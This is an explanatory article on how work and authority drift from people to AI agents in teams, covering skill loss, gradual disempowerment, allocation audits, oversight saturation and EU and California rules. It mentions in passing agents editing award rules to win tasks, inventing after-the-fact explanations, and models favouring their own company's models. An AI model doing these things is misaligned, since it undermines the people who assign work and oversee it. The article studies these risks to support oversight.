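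The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, and may have grown used to waiting for its marks, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors no longer have the AI, which would make a handover of work to AI easier to reverse.

In both studies, though, the doctors still handled the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, with or without marks on the screen. A programmer who leaves all payroll repairs to an agent gets no practice, so these results may underestimate how much skill the programmer would lose.

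### The argument that small handovers add up

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies. People influence governments and markets by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because governments and firms need their work. A government that depends on taxes on wages has a reason to keep its people educated and productive. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, that reason would weaken, as it has in some states that depend on oil revenue.

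Competition also pushes firms to give AI more control, because a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. The winners can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the shift harder to stop. This can happen even if no AI seeks power and every system does what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think people could remain rich while directing less and less of the economy, or in the worst case struggle to meet their basic needs.

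The central step in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* is that if AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, people will give it most decisions where competence matters, and so lose control of the future.

The argument applies to a team because bargaining power depends on the disagreement outcome. Today the programmer can refuse an unfair division because the team would struggle without a programmer. If the agent could do all twelve tasks, the team would lose little by ignoring the refusal. The programmer might still have a formal right to reject proposals, but would have much less bargaining power.

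Critics reply that handing decisions to an AI can be right. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an *aligned* AI, one that reliably pursued what people want, could decide better. Keeping such an AI out of important decisions could then be a serious mistake. Another objection in the post is that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge.

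This reply is strong for a single task, such as an operation, where the patient loses nothing by having the better surgeon. It is weaker for a long series of handovers, because each one can reduce people's ability to notice a problem and reverse it. For example, a team that discovers in its third year that the agent mishandles tax rules may no longer have anyone who knows those rules.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a better reason to expect a correction. Jedlička argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include the feedback that strengthens a shift but omit the feedback that would slow it. People resist, organise and change their minds, and new technology gives them options they can decline. Jedlička also counts lock-in among the social mechanisms that matter, so the criticism doesn't imply that every shift will reverse.

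The lock-in model has the flaw that Jedlička describes, because nobody in it notices what is happening. If the team does notice, a mild correction works in the model if it comes early. Suppose the team reserves one task in ten for the person, regardless of the bids. With $k$ at 8, a person whose skill starts at 0.48 then gets 51% of the tasks in the first round instead of 46%, and eventually does about 98%. But a person whose skill has already fallen to 0.4 ends up with only about 15%.

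### How to tell drift from a good decision

A growing lead for the agent could mean that the agent improved or that the person got worse. The table gives invented success rates for two teams. In both, the agent leads by 20 percentage points in December.

| | Agent, January | Agent, December | Programmer, January | Programmer, December | Programmer after a month's practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
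| Team A | 60% | 85% | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Team B | 60% | 65% | 70% | 45% | 70% |

A team can test whether work should shift to the agent by comparing it with a person who is in practice, counting the time people spend checking the agent's work. Team A's agent would still win, so the shift is probably right. Team B's agent wins only because the programmer it competes with is out of practice. Team B could learn this by giving the programmer some repairs again, or by awarding some repairs at random to keep a fair comparison going.

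Practice takes time, so Team B shouldn't automatically reverse the shift. Suppose it has 200 repairs a year, each failure wastes six hours, and checking takes the same time whether the agent or the practised programmer does the repair. The programmer would fail ten fewer times than the agent, saving 60 hours. Practice would therefore save time overall if it took 40 hours a year, but not if it took 100.

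The team should also count the value of having an alternative to the agent. In the earlier bargaining example, the fair price for an agent's work rose from \$550 to \$2,550 when the firm's own staff could no longer do the job and its best alternative became much more expensive. So even Team A might pay somebody to stay in practice, as a form of insurance.

Authority needs to be assessed separately from work, because an agent can be the best worker for a task without being the best judge of who should do it. A team can ask who chose the current rule, whether that person understood what it would hand over, and whether somebody could change it this week. For example, a manager who lets the agent assign routine repairs for three months and then reviews the results has decided to delegate that authority. If the agent assigns repairs because someone clicked "don't ask again" in March, authority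 has drifted to it without such a decision, even if it assigns them well.

### Whether negotiation is the cause

No study discussed here isolates negotiation as a cause of any of the three shifts. Claude Code's users gave it more freedom without bargaining over tasks, and the Polish doctors did not negotiate with the program that marked their screens. Drift can evidently begin without negotiation, when a person assigns all the work or a company changes a default.

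The experiments on allocation can't show whether repeated negotiation moves work and authority to the AI. Abuhaimed and Sen's pairs worked together for only four rounds, and each partner had to do half the tasks, so the agent's share could not grow. Participants in the Lego experiments built their kits in a single visit. In the Diagon market, agents traded with one another for longer, but no people took part.

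Negotiation could speed up the movement of work and authority to the AI. An agent can bid on everything at once, argue persuasively and cite a long record. But a proposal gives the programmer a chance to refuse, and a manager could see from a log of bids that the agent's share of the work had risen from, say, 40% to 80%. Under "human assigns", the same shift could happen through hundreds of small requests that nobody adds up. Which effect is larger probably depends on how carefully people read the proposals.

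A useful experiment would randomly assign teams to "human assigns" or "agent proposes", with the same agent and similar work, and follow them for several months. If the agent's final share of the work had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across teams, researchers would need roughly 63 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. They would also have to record who made each allocation decision. They could then take the agent away for a week, as the Norwegian trial took away the detection program, and see which programmers could still do the work.

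## How the allocation itself could be overseen

In the earlier example with four tasks, suppose the agent sorts the bug reports and the programmer writes the tests. Both do good work, but the two tasks take 80 minutes in total, and would take 50 if they swapped. Someone who reads the sorted reports and runs the tests will find nothing wrong, because neither result shows how the other worker would have done. To find a bad division of work, a team has to look at who got each task, who else could have had it, and what rule decided the assignment.

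### What good results can hide

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 language models that could hand parts of long tasks to one another. The researchers varied what a model could learn about the others' skills. The average quality of the finished work barely changed, but the share of handovers that went to the model with the best record for the skill ranged from 7.5% to 29.5%. By an optimistic estimate, perfect choices would have raised scores by 15 to 31 percentage points. A manager who saw only the scores could not have told that some conditions led to much better choices than others. No people took part, so the size of the gap in a team of humans and AI agents is unknown.

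A reviewer who repairs mistakes can also hide them from whoever makes the next award. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. In one worked example, an agent gets 66.7% of its work right, and a reviewer catches and corrects 70% of the errors:

$$0.667 + 0.333 \times 0.70 = 0.90.$$

The finished work is 90% right, so the agent looks 35% more competent than it is. If the team scores bids against finished work, the agent wins new tasks partly because of the programmer's repairs. The team can avoid this by recording whether the agent's work was right before anyone corrected it.

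The agent's share of the tasks can also be a misleading measure of its influence. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) points out that an AI can gain influence by framing problems, suggesting how to judge the work or recommending when to stop, even if its share of the work hardly changes.

### Who may change the rules

The award rule, the task list and the list of reserved tasks determine many awards before anyone bids. In the four-task example, the rule adds checking time to the agent's bid, so a person handles the data deletion. If the agent could edit the rule, it could remove the added checking time and win the deletion with the same bid.

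An agent that gains from winning tasks shouldn't decide any of these matters, and neither should its maker if the maker charges by use. A programmer who bids against the agent has a similar conflict of interest, so a small team may need a manager or a colleague from another team to approve changes.

*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) discusses a similar choice for people who supervise groups of robots. Deciding when to change the robots' level of autonomy adds to the supervisor's workload, but leaving that decision to the automation takes away the supervisor's authority to delegate. A mixed system might let the automation decide only when time is very short. Award rules seldom need changing within minutes, so the extra work for people is a weak reason to let an agent change them.

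One possible division of these rights is:

| Change | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the award rule | Suggest a change | Two people who don't bid under the rule |
| Split, merge or add tasks | Suggest a change | The person who answers for the work |
| Reserve another task for people | Suggest it | Any member of the team, at once |
| Open a reserved task to bids | Supply its record if asked | Two people who don't bid under the rule |

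Reserving a task is deliberately easier than opening one, since a team can quickly reverse a needless reservation.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines two kinds of delegation that would support these rights. One is valid only if several people authorise it, and the other expires on a set date. The award rule also has to be stored where the agent's account can't change it, or the rights will have no effect. Tomašev and colleagues suggest writing permissions as code, so that an organisation can keep every version and check a new one before using it. A team could treat its award rule the same way, and test a new version by running last month's bids through it and listing which tasks would have gone to somebody else.

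That list might take an hour to read, which is little time for something that happens a few times a year. The most likely failure is that two busy people approve the change without reading it. An agent could also influence awards without changing the rule, for example by describing a task as high-stakes. These decision rights are a proposal, and the works cited here do not test them in a mixed team.

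### What to record about each award

A record of each award lets somebody reconstruct the decision later. This invented one is for a repair to the payroll code:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Task as announced | Correct overtime pay for part-time staff and pass all 40 tests by Thursday |
| Who wrote the announcement | The agent, with edits by the programmer |
| All bids | Agent: 15 minutes; programmer: 90 minutes |
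| Reason for the award | Lowest total under version 7 of the rule: agent 45 minutes, including 30 for checking |
| Human override | None |
| Actual checking cost | 55 minutes |
| Outcome before correction | Two tests failed |
| Outcome after correction | All tests passed, after the programmer spent 40 minutes on repairs |

The programmer's 90-minute bid was better than the 45-minute bid that won, because the repair actually took 15 + 55 + 40 = 110 minutes. Someone who looked only at the finished code would have seen 40 passing tests and missed the mistake in the award.

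The losing bids matter because they show what the alternative was, or that there was none, for instance because the agent won within seconds and the programmer never bid. The program that applies the allocation rule should record the reason for each allocation, since an agent could make up an appealing explanation afterwards.

*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) lists what a written assignment for a coding agent should contain, including what is outside the task, what counts as success, and which files the agent may change. If a task announcement leaves these out, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent failed or the task was badly described. For agents that subcontract, Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent record of who delegated what to whom.

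If a person spent two minutes filling in each record, the records for 1,000 tasks a week would take 33 hours. Software should therefore fill in nearly everything, and people should write only a sentence when they override an award. The records can still fail as oversight if nobody reads them. They also show in detail how fast each employee works, which creates legal duties and may lead people to bid cautiously.

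### Assigning some tasks by lot

Even a complete record can be misleading about who is better at a type of work, because the award rule determined who did which tasks. If the programmer is better than the agent at both easy and hard repairs, but the rule gives the agent most of the easy ones, the agent can still have the higher overall success rate.

| | Agent | Programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy repairs | 90% | 95% |
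| Success on hard repairs | 40% | 60% |
| Repairs awarded | 80 easy, 20 hard | 20 easy, 80 hard |
| Success rate in the record | 80% | 67% |
| Success rate if each had half of each kind | 65% | 77.5% |

The agent is 13 points ahead in the record, although it would be 12.5 points behind on the same mix of work. Separating easy repairs from hard ones would correct the comparison in this case, but a team can't separate tasks by differences that nobody recorded.

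Random assignment deals with both kinds of difference. After the bids are in, a program selects a small share of the suitable tasks and assigns each one to the person or the agent at random, with equal odds. Over many tasks, both get about the same mix of tasks. The person also gets some practice at work the agent would otherwise have won.

To tell a success rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, each side needs about

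$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

tasks. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the two sides are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. For 70% and 60%, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21+0.24)}{0.01} \approx 353,$$

so 360 tasks a side is a sensible target. A team with 1,000 suitable tasks a week that assigns 5% of them by lot gets 25 a side each week, and needs about 15 weeks.

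The programmer with twelve tasks a week would need about 23 years to complete the comparison. Even if a coin flip decided half of the twelve, it would take 120 weeks. A team this small can either look only for large differences (detecting 70% against 50% takes about 90 tasks in each group) or pool its results with similar teams.

The audit causes some extra failures because it sends half its tasks to the weaker side, but it is worth running for a team of this size. With a 10-point difference between the sides, the 360 tasks sent to the weaker side produce about 36 extra failures over the 15 weeks. If the ordinary rule had been sending the other 950 tasks a week to the weaker side, it would have caused about 95 extra failures every week.

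The team should exclude reserved tasks from the draw, along with tasks that one side lacks the skill or permission to do and tasks where a failure would be serious or hard to undo, such as deleting customer data. Urgent work may have to go to whoever is free. If one task changes how much work another takes, as with the bug reports and the customer call, the two should enter the draw as one bundle. The team has to settle these exclusions before the draw, or people may withdraw the tasks they expect to do badly. The result applies only to the kinds of work that stayed in the draw.

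An AI agent shouldn't make the random draw. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to pick about 1% of customer requests at random for human review. In one test with 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol picked 17, close to the target. But all 17 were among the 18 requests whose identification numbers were in the lowest 1% of the possible range. In an earlier test of the same size, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked none, Claude Sonnet 5 picked two and GPT-6 Luna picked four.

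When Ezaki and colleagues supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost perfectly. Ordinary trusted code should therefore generate the numbers, and it may as well make the selection too. If the draw were predictable, somebody who could choose a ticket's number could keep that ticket out of the audit.

The findings also go out of date. A maker may replace its model well within 15 weeks, and the old results may not hold for the new one. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, builds this into a rule for banks that let software approve or block payments. The software may act alone only if

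$$U + L \times \text{average age of the evidence} \leq \text{risk limit},$$

where $U$ is a cautious estimate of the error rate from random audits and $L$ is how fast the bank assumes the error rate could rise. Suppose $U$ is 3%, $L$ is 0.2 points a week and the limit is 5%. Evidence with an average age of eight weeks passes, at 4.6%, but at twelve weeks it fails, at 5.4%.

Deng proves that any such guarantee requires an assumption about how fast the risk can change, so choosing $L$ is partly a judgement. In simulations on public fraud data, too few audits delayed automation, and too many added more work than they saved. These audits checked the software's decisions but did not compare the software with a person doing the same job.

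A team can get that comparison without risking live work by repeating finished tasks. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, work out which tasks to repeat with the person alone and which with the agent alone. A program picks tasks at random and records each one's chance of selection, and a task with a one-in-five chance counts five times. The customer already has a result, so a team could include riskier work by repeating it on a copy of the data. The drawback is paying for the work twice.

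In six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. A hospital that had compared only doctors with and without AI would have wrongly concluded that doctors with AI were the best arrangement. Khosravi and Huo tested their selection rule on simulated data and on a design based on a real X-ray study, so its value in a software team is unproven.

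Checking only the cases an AI is unsure about takes less human effort than random auditing. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) tests this for labelling news articles and other data. This kind of checking can find wrong labels, but it can't reveal that the whole job should have gone to a person.

### Limits, alerts and fresh starts

A random audit takes weeks to produce results, and the division of work can change a lot in the meantime. A simple limit might allow the agent to do at most 80% of any type of task. If the agent succeeds at 85% of repairs and a practised programmer at 75%, the limit leads to two extra failures per 100 repairs. It works best if introduced early, because a programmer who has already lost the skill will fail more often at their 20 repairs. An agent could get around a limit on the number of tasks by taking the large ones, so the limit should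 cover hours too. In Abuhaimed and Sen's study, pairs worked under a 50% limit, but no group worked without one for comparison.

An alert is less disruptive because it doesn't block anything. It notifies a person when the agent's share changes quickly, or when people override the agent's proposals much more or less often than usual. Suppose that, for each type of task, people normally change 10 of 100 proposals a month, and the alert sounds if they change fewer than 4 or more than 16. Chance alone would set it off in about 3% of months. With 20 types of task, that is roughly one false alarm every two months, which a manager can handle.

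The same alert is slow to detect a real change. If people become careless and the override rate halves to 5%, the alert has only about a one-in-four chance of sounding in any given month. A fall in overrides may also mean that the proposals have improved. Planting a few wrong proposals would help distinguish carelessness from better proposals.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a stronger response, an automatic "circuit breaker" that cancels an agent's permissions when its reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious. They haven't tested it. It would work well for one agent among many, but if one agent does nearly all the payroll work, cancelling its permissions also stops the payroll.

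A team can also divide a type of work from scratch every few months. If awards expire, this happens by default, because somebody has to renew them. When deciding who gets the work, the team should rely mainly on results from tasks it assigned at random, because ordinary records favour whoever already has the work.

Reassigning tasks takes planning time, and a programmer may need a week to relearn the payroll code, so too many changes would waste more than they gained. Tomašev and colleagues worry about tasks passing back and forth between barely qualified workers, and suggest a waiting period before anyone can bid again. A busy team is probably more likely to have the opposite problem, with a manager renewing every award unchanged. This measure, too, is only a proposal.

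### Keeping people able to take work back

The right to take work back from an agent is of little use if nobody else can do the work. A team can test this with a timed drill in which a programmer repairs a copy of the payroll code without the agent. The drill should include switching off the agent's access and finding the passwords and notes that a person would need. Half a day each quarter for two programmers takes 32 hours a year. An easy drill announced weeks ahead would give false comfort. Pedersen and colleagues ran something close to such a drill in their 2026 trial, which measured how well Norwegian doctors did after they stopped using a detection program.

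Tomašev and colleagues would also give people regular work to maintain and develop their skills. They suggest a system should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks it would otherwise give to an agent. Experts who review an agent's work could stay mentally involved by writing down their reasoning or listing ways the work might fail. For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress and choose tasks slightly beyond their current ability. An agent might provide a template at first and then help less as the person improves.

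Busywork would be a poor choice for the tasks AI assigns to humans, although The Decoder's headline describes them that way (*Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*). *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models the difference between tasks that train people, such as proofs in calculus, and easy repeated tasks, such as simple arithmetic, which are less likely to improve their skills. If an AI agent hands back only the spelling fixes to a programmer, the programmer will do a fair share of the tasks and still forget how payroll works.

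Tomašev and colleagues don't say how much practice is enough, and "occasionally" may be too little. If a team has 40 payroll repairs a year and assigns 5% by lot, the programmer gets about one. In the model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), people need to do more of the work to keep their skill as the AI becomes more reliable, because they get less practice from its failures. A fixed quota of practice that is enough with this year's agent could therefore be too small with a more reliable one next year, even though practice will seem less necessary then. In the model, the extra practice also lowers the firm's current output.

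*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers the case of a narrow skill that people always delegate first. It finds no sure remedy, partly because delegating that skill may free the most time for difficult judgements. A team could at least identify such skills and prioritise them in its drills.

A system that tracks junior programmers and picks their tasks would have a lot of control over their training, and it might be wrong about what they need. A senior colleague could review its choices each month, and the juniors could ask for different tasks. Tomašev and colleagues did not test any of their proposals on skills.

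### Splitting work and limiting the number of agents

People can also lose control of the allocation because they can't keep up with checking the results. To address this, Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, in which an agent may receive a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until each piece suits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

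For the login page, one piece might reject wrong passwords and another might lock an account after five attempts, each with its own test. This makes errors easier to find, and also gives the award rule better data on checking costs. But the pieces can all pass while the page as a whole fails, perhaps because a customer who resets a password stays locked out. Small errors also add up. Suppose each of ten pieces has a 5% chance of an error and its check catches 90% of errors. The chance that at least one error survives is

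$$1-(1-0.05 \times 0.10)^{10} \approx 4.9\%.$$

Some work is also hard to split into tasks with clear tests. For example, no test can show whether the programmer asked the finance department the right questions about its monthly report. Under this principle such work would stay with people, which seems reasonable, but a manager under pressure might replace a good question with one that is easier to test. And since agents do well at small tasks with clear tests, splitting all work this way could unintentionally shift more of it to them.

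The number of agents one person can supervise is their *span of control*, a term from management. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They say the answer depends on the task and on how serious a failure would be, but they don't give a number. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, calls their framework conceptual and notes that it leaves implementation open.

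A formula from Azevedo can produce a rough number. Let $s$ be the agent's success rate, $c$ the share of errors a reviewer catches and corrects, and $p$ the success rate the team wants. The reviewer has to check at least a share

$$r = \frac{p-s}{(1-s)c}$$

of the work. If $s$ is 55%, $c$ is 65% and $p$ is 80%, the reviewer has to check 85% of it. Somebody who can check 30 results a day can then cover about 35 tasks. If each agent finishes ten tasks a day, that person can supervise three agents.

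The answer depends heavily on what share of errors the reviewer catches. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a reviewer caught errors at that rate, checking everything would raise success from 55% to just 61%, so the team couldn't reach 80% even with one agent.

In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 people used a tool for supervising several coding agents at once. They ran an average of 3.25 agents in parallel, about one more than without the tool. Most preferred the tool, although one worried about giving up control and admitted to "not thinking as hard". People may well choose to run more agents than they can supervise properly. A better way to find how many they can supervise would be to plant errors in the work and add agents until the reviewer misses too many. A low limit on agents per person would leave some agents idle, and its main weakness is that a busy person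 can keep to it while barely looking at the work.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result *oversight saturation* and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before a particular failure gets through.

### Who should review the awards

Someone who gains nothing from the awards needs to read the records, audits and alerts. This rules out the agent, its maker, and any manager whose bonus depends on using more AI. Each month, a colleague from another team could compare 50 randomly chosen awards with the results of the lottery. At five minutes each, this would take about four hours.

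Yurrita and colleagues' guidelines include periodic audits of human-agent teams, and make the wider organisation, rather than the team, responsible for those audits. Ten more experts assessed the guidelines and thought they could help prevent problems, but this is expert opinion, not evidence from teams in operation.

An outside reviewer may not know enough about payroll code to see that an award was foolish, and may also lack the power to act. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) observes that a critic can find a problem without having the authority to stop the work. A reviewer should therefore be able to suspend an award rule. The previous rule would then apply until the people responsible make a decision.

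Another AI could do much of the reading. Each week it could go through all 1,000 records, compare how much checking each task was expected to need with how much it actually needed, and pick out awards that look odd. A person with four hours a month can't do that, and the AI also has no career or friendships to protect.

A language model that allocates tasks may be biased about who should get them. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with various tasks. All eight rated the experts higher on average. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and asked them to bet on one. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. When the predictions were about students' performance, the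 models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time, although it was the better predictor in only half the trials.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Gao and colleagues tested more recent models and found a different bias, with some handing work to models from their own company 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. The more lasting lesson is that asking a model whether it is fair to people reveals little about how it will choose.

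A team can test its AI reviewer for both biases by giving it the same award twice with the names of the person and the agent swapped, or with another company's name on the agent. The verdict should stay the same. In ordinary use, the reviewer doesn't need to see the names, although details such as a 15-minute bid may reveal which one is the agent.

Using a model from a different company would reduce the conflict of interest, but different models often make the same mistakes. The AI reviewer is therefore most useful for finding awards that deserve attention. A person should still read some of the awards it passed, chosen by ordinary code, and decide whether to suspend the rule.

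## What the law requires when software assigns work

A software team can choose whether to keep award records or let somebody suspend the award rule, but similar safeguards are becoming compulsory for some companies that assign work through an app. The European Union's two main laws on this, the Platform Work Directive and the AI Act, deal mainly with software that manages people, so they fit a delivery app better than a coding agent that competes with a programmer for tasks.

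### What platforms owe their workers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) applies to *digital labour platforms*. These are businesses that provide a service at least partly online at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. The definition covers a food delivery app but not a website that only lists local cleaners. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

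The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers, including who gets which assignments, how the work is organised, what each assignment pays and whether to suspend an account. Because the rules extend to systems that only support a decision, a platform can't avoid them by having a dispatcher click "approve" on every assignment an agent proposes.

Platforms must tell workers in writing that they use such a system and what kinds of decision it makes. They must also disclose the main factors in those decisions, the weight of each, and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. A courier might learn, for example, that distance counts most and that refusing orders lowers their priority. Workers must get this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask.

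A platform may not use its systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, so a language model that allocates jobs couldn't read couriers' messages to guess who is tired.

The platform must also have people oversee the system. At least every two years, it must evaluate, with workers' representatives involved, how individual decisions have affected working conditions and equal treatment. It needs enough trained staff with the authority to override the software, and it may not punish them for doing so. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The general duty of oversight is continuous, but two years is a long time between evaluations when the system's maker may replace the underlying model several times in that period.

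Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that the system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person. If they ask for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. A reply after two weeks is nearly useless to a courier who missed out on a single delivery, but it could help one who has had few offers for a month. Some self-employed people who sell to consumers through a platform have to rely on a separate regulation instead.

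These rights address a real problem, since workers have little room to negotiate if they are penalized for refusing work. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes this case and Human Rights Watch research in about a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

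### Where the directive is in force

Most workers can't yet rely on the new rights. The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to bring into force by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three of these, all but Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia met parts of the directive, and about ten states had finished consultations or published plans. Eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

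The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late in writing a directive into national law. Until they do, workers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. Older laws still offer some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

### When task allocation is high-risk

The AI Act also covers ordinary employers. Its Annex III lists *high-risk* uses of AI, which are legal but bring extra duties for the system's maker and user. The list includes AI intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

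The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this phrase broadly. Punctuality, response times and performance ratings count as behaviour or traits, but neutral facts that prevent someone from doing the job, such as being unavailable or in the wrong place, do not. The table applies this distinction to a team that uses AI to choose between people.

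| Why the AI gives somebody a task | Likely to be high-risk? |
|---|---|
| They are the only one free this afternoon | No |
| They are the only one in the right city | No |
| They usually answer requests fastest | Yes |
| They have the best record on similar repairs | Yes |
| They offered to do it in the fewest minutes | Unclear |

Adding human approval does not by itself remove a system from the list. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory uses, but never a system that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their performance at work.

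The guidelines are only a draft. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) dates them to 19 May 2026, with comments open until 23 June.

### Oversight and employers' duties

Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

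Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggested that awareness is a weak safeguard. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a firm could give them every required button and warning and they might still approve nearly everything.

Article 26 sets the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, including employers. They have to:

- follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system works;
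- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The last duty is to inform workers, but the article does not require their agreement. A programmer may therefore learn that an AI will allocate tasks and still have no say in how it does so.

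None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk obligations. Another guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delay for Annex III uses at 16 months, which moves their start date to 2 December 2027.

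### Two rules outside the EU

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover the "allocation or assignment of work" to employees. Larger businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules, which include a requirement to give notice before using it. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a manager knows how to interpret the output, reviews it and can change the decision. The "agent proposes" arrangement could therefore fall outside California's rules but inside the EU's. That depends largely on whether the manager actually reviews the output, which is hard to establish from approvals alone.

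Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required companies that use algorithms to dispatch workers to protect those workers' pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that distribute orders and set working hours.

### An agent whose bid decides a colleague's work

Suppose an ordinary software company in Slovakia uses open bidding. The agent wins the tests and bug reports, which leaves the programmer with the data deletion and the customer call. Slovakia has implemented the Platform Work Directive, but the directive doesn't help the programmer, because a company that divides work among its own employees is not normally a digital labour platform.

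The answer changes if the company runs a website where customers hire freelance programmers and lets AI agents bid for the same jobs. The rule for awarding jobs then determines which ones the freelancers get. The company would have to tell freelancers the main factors in that rule, such as price and the time needed to check the work, and explain to any freelancer who asked why they lost a job.

The AI Act matters more for an ordinary company, but it is unclear how it applies. A fixed rule that adds up minutes is probably not AI under the Act, because people wrote every step. But the bidding agent is AI. The European Commission would treat linked AI systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, so a regulator might look at the whole auction, including any AI that scores or adjusts the bids.

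To be high-risk, the auction would still have to allocate tasks by behaviour or personal traits. A programmer's offer to do a job in 30 minutes is neither a neutral fact like location nor a record of past behaviour. But if an AI corrects that offer using the programmer's earlier results, the auction relies on a performance record and is very likely high-risk. Correcting bids makes awards more accurate but may also subject the auction to stricter rules. The company could reduce this problem by correcting only the agent's bids, since the agent's record is not information about a person. It would then have to accept the programmer's estimates even when they are optimistic.

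The company should also be careful about giving a general-purpose agent this job. Under Article 25, a firm that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the maker's duties as well as the user's. An instruction such as "assign this week's repairs according to everyone's track record" could count as such a change.

Even if the auction is classed as high-risk, complying with the Act won't necessarily reveal a bad division of work. The Act's rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, and a division that only wastes half an hour doesn't threaten any of these.

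### An agent that takes tasks only for itself

Now suppose the agent checks the team's list every night and takes any software repair it expects to finish. By morning it has taken eight of the twelve tasks. Nobody has assigned the programmer anything, but the four tasks left are the programmer's work for the day.

This agent is probably not high-risk. Its maker intends it to repair software, and it chooses tasks by its own chance of success, without considering anyone's behaviour. It could still affect the programmer in the way that worries the Commission, which points out in its draft guidelines that complex or visible assignments can lead to promotion, while repetitive ones may prevent it. That concern doesn't bring the agent under the high-risk rules, because the list in Annex III is exhaustive.

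A small change in the agent could change whether it is high-risk. If it took the repairs that this programmer usually does slowly, it would be using the programmer's behaviour to divide the work. Two agents could therefore leave the programmer with the same four tasks, even though only one of the agents might be high-risk.

The directive would probably go further on a platform. Platforms must disclose every category of automated decision that affects workers "in any manner", which should include a decision to let agents take jobs before freelancers see them. The directive's introduction also mentions explanations for "the lack of a decision", so a freelancer who was never offered a job might be able to ask why. But an introduction only guides how courts read a law and doesn't create rights itself.

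An older EU directive requires employers above a certain size to consult staff representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised. A plan to give all repairs to agents might qualify. The rule is harder to apply if repairs shift to agents gradually, because no single decision causes the change and the duty to consult may never begin.

### Whether to extend the rules

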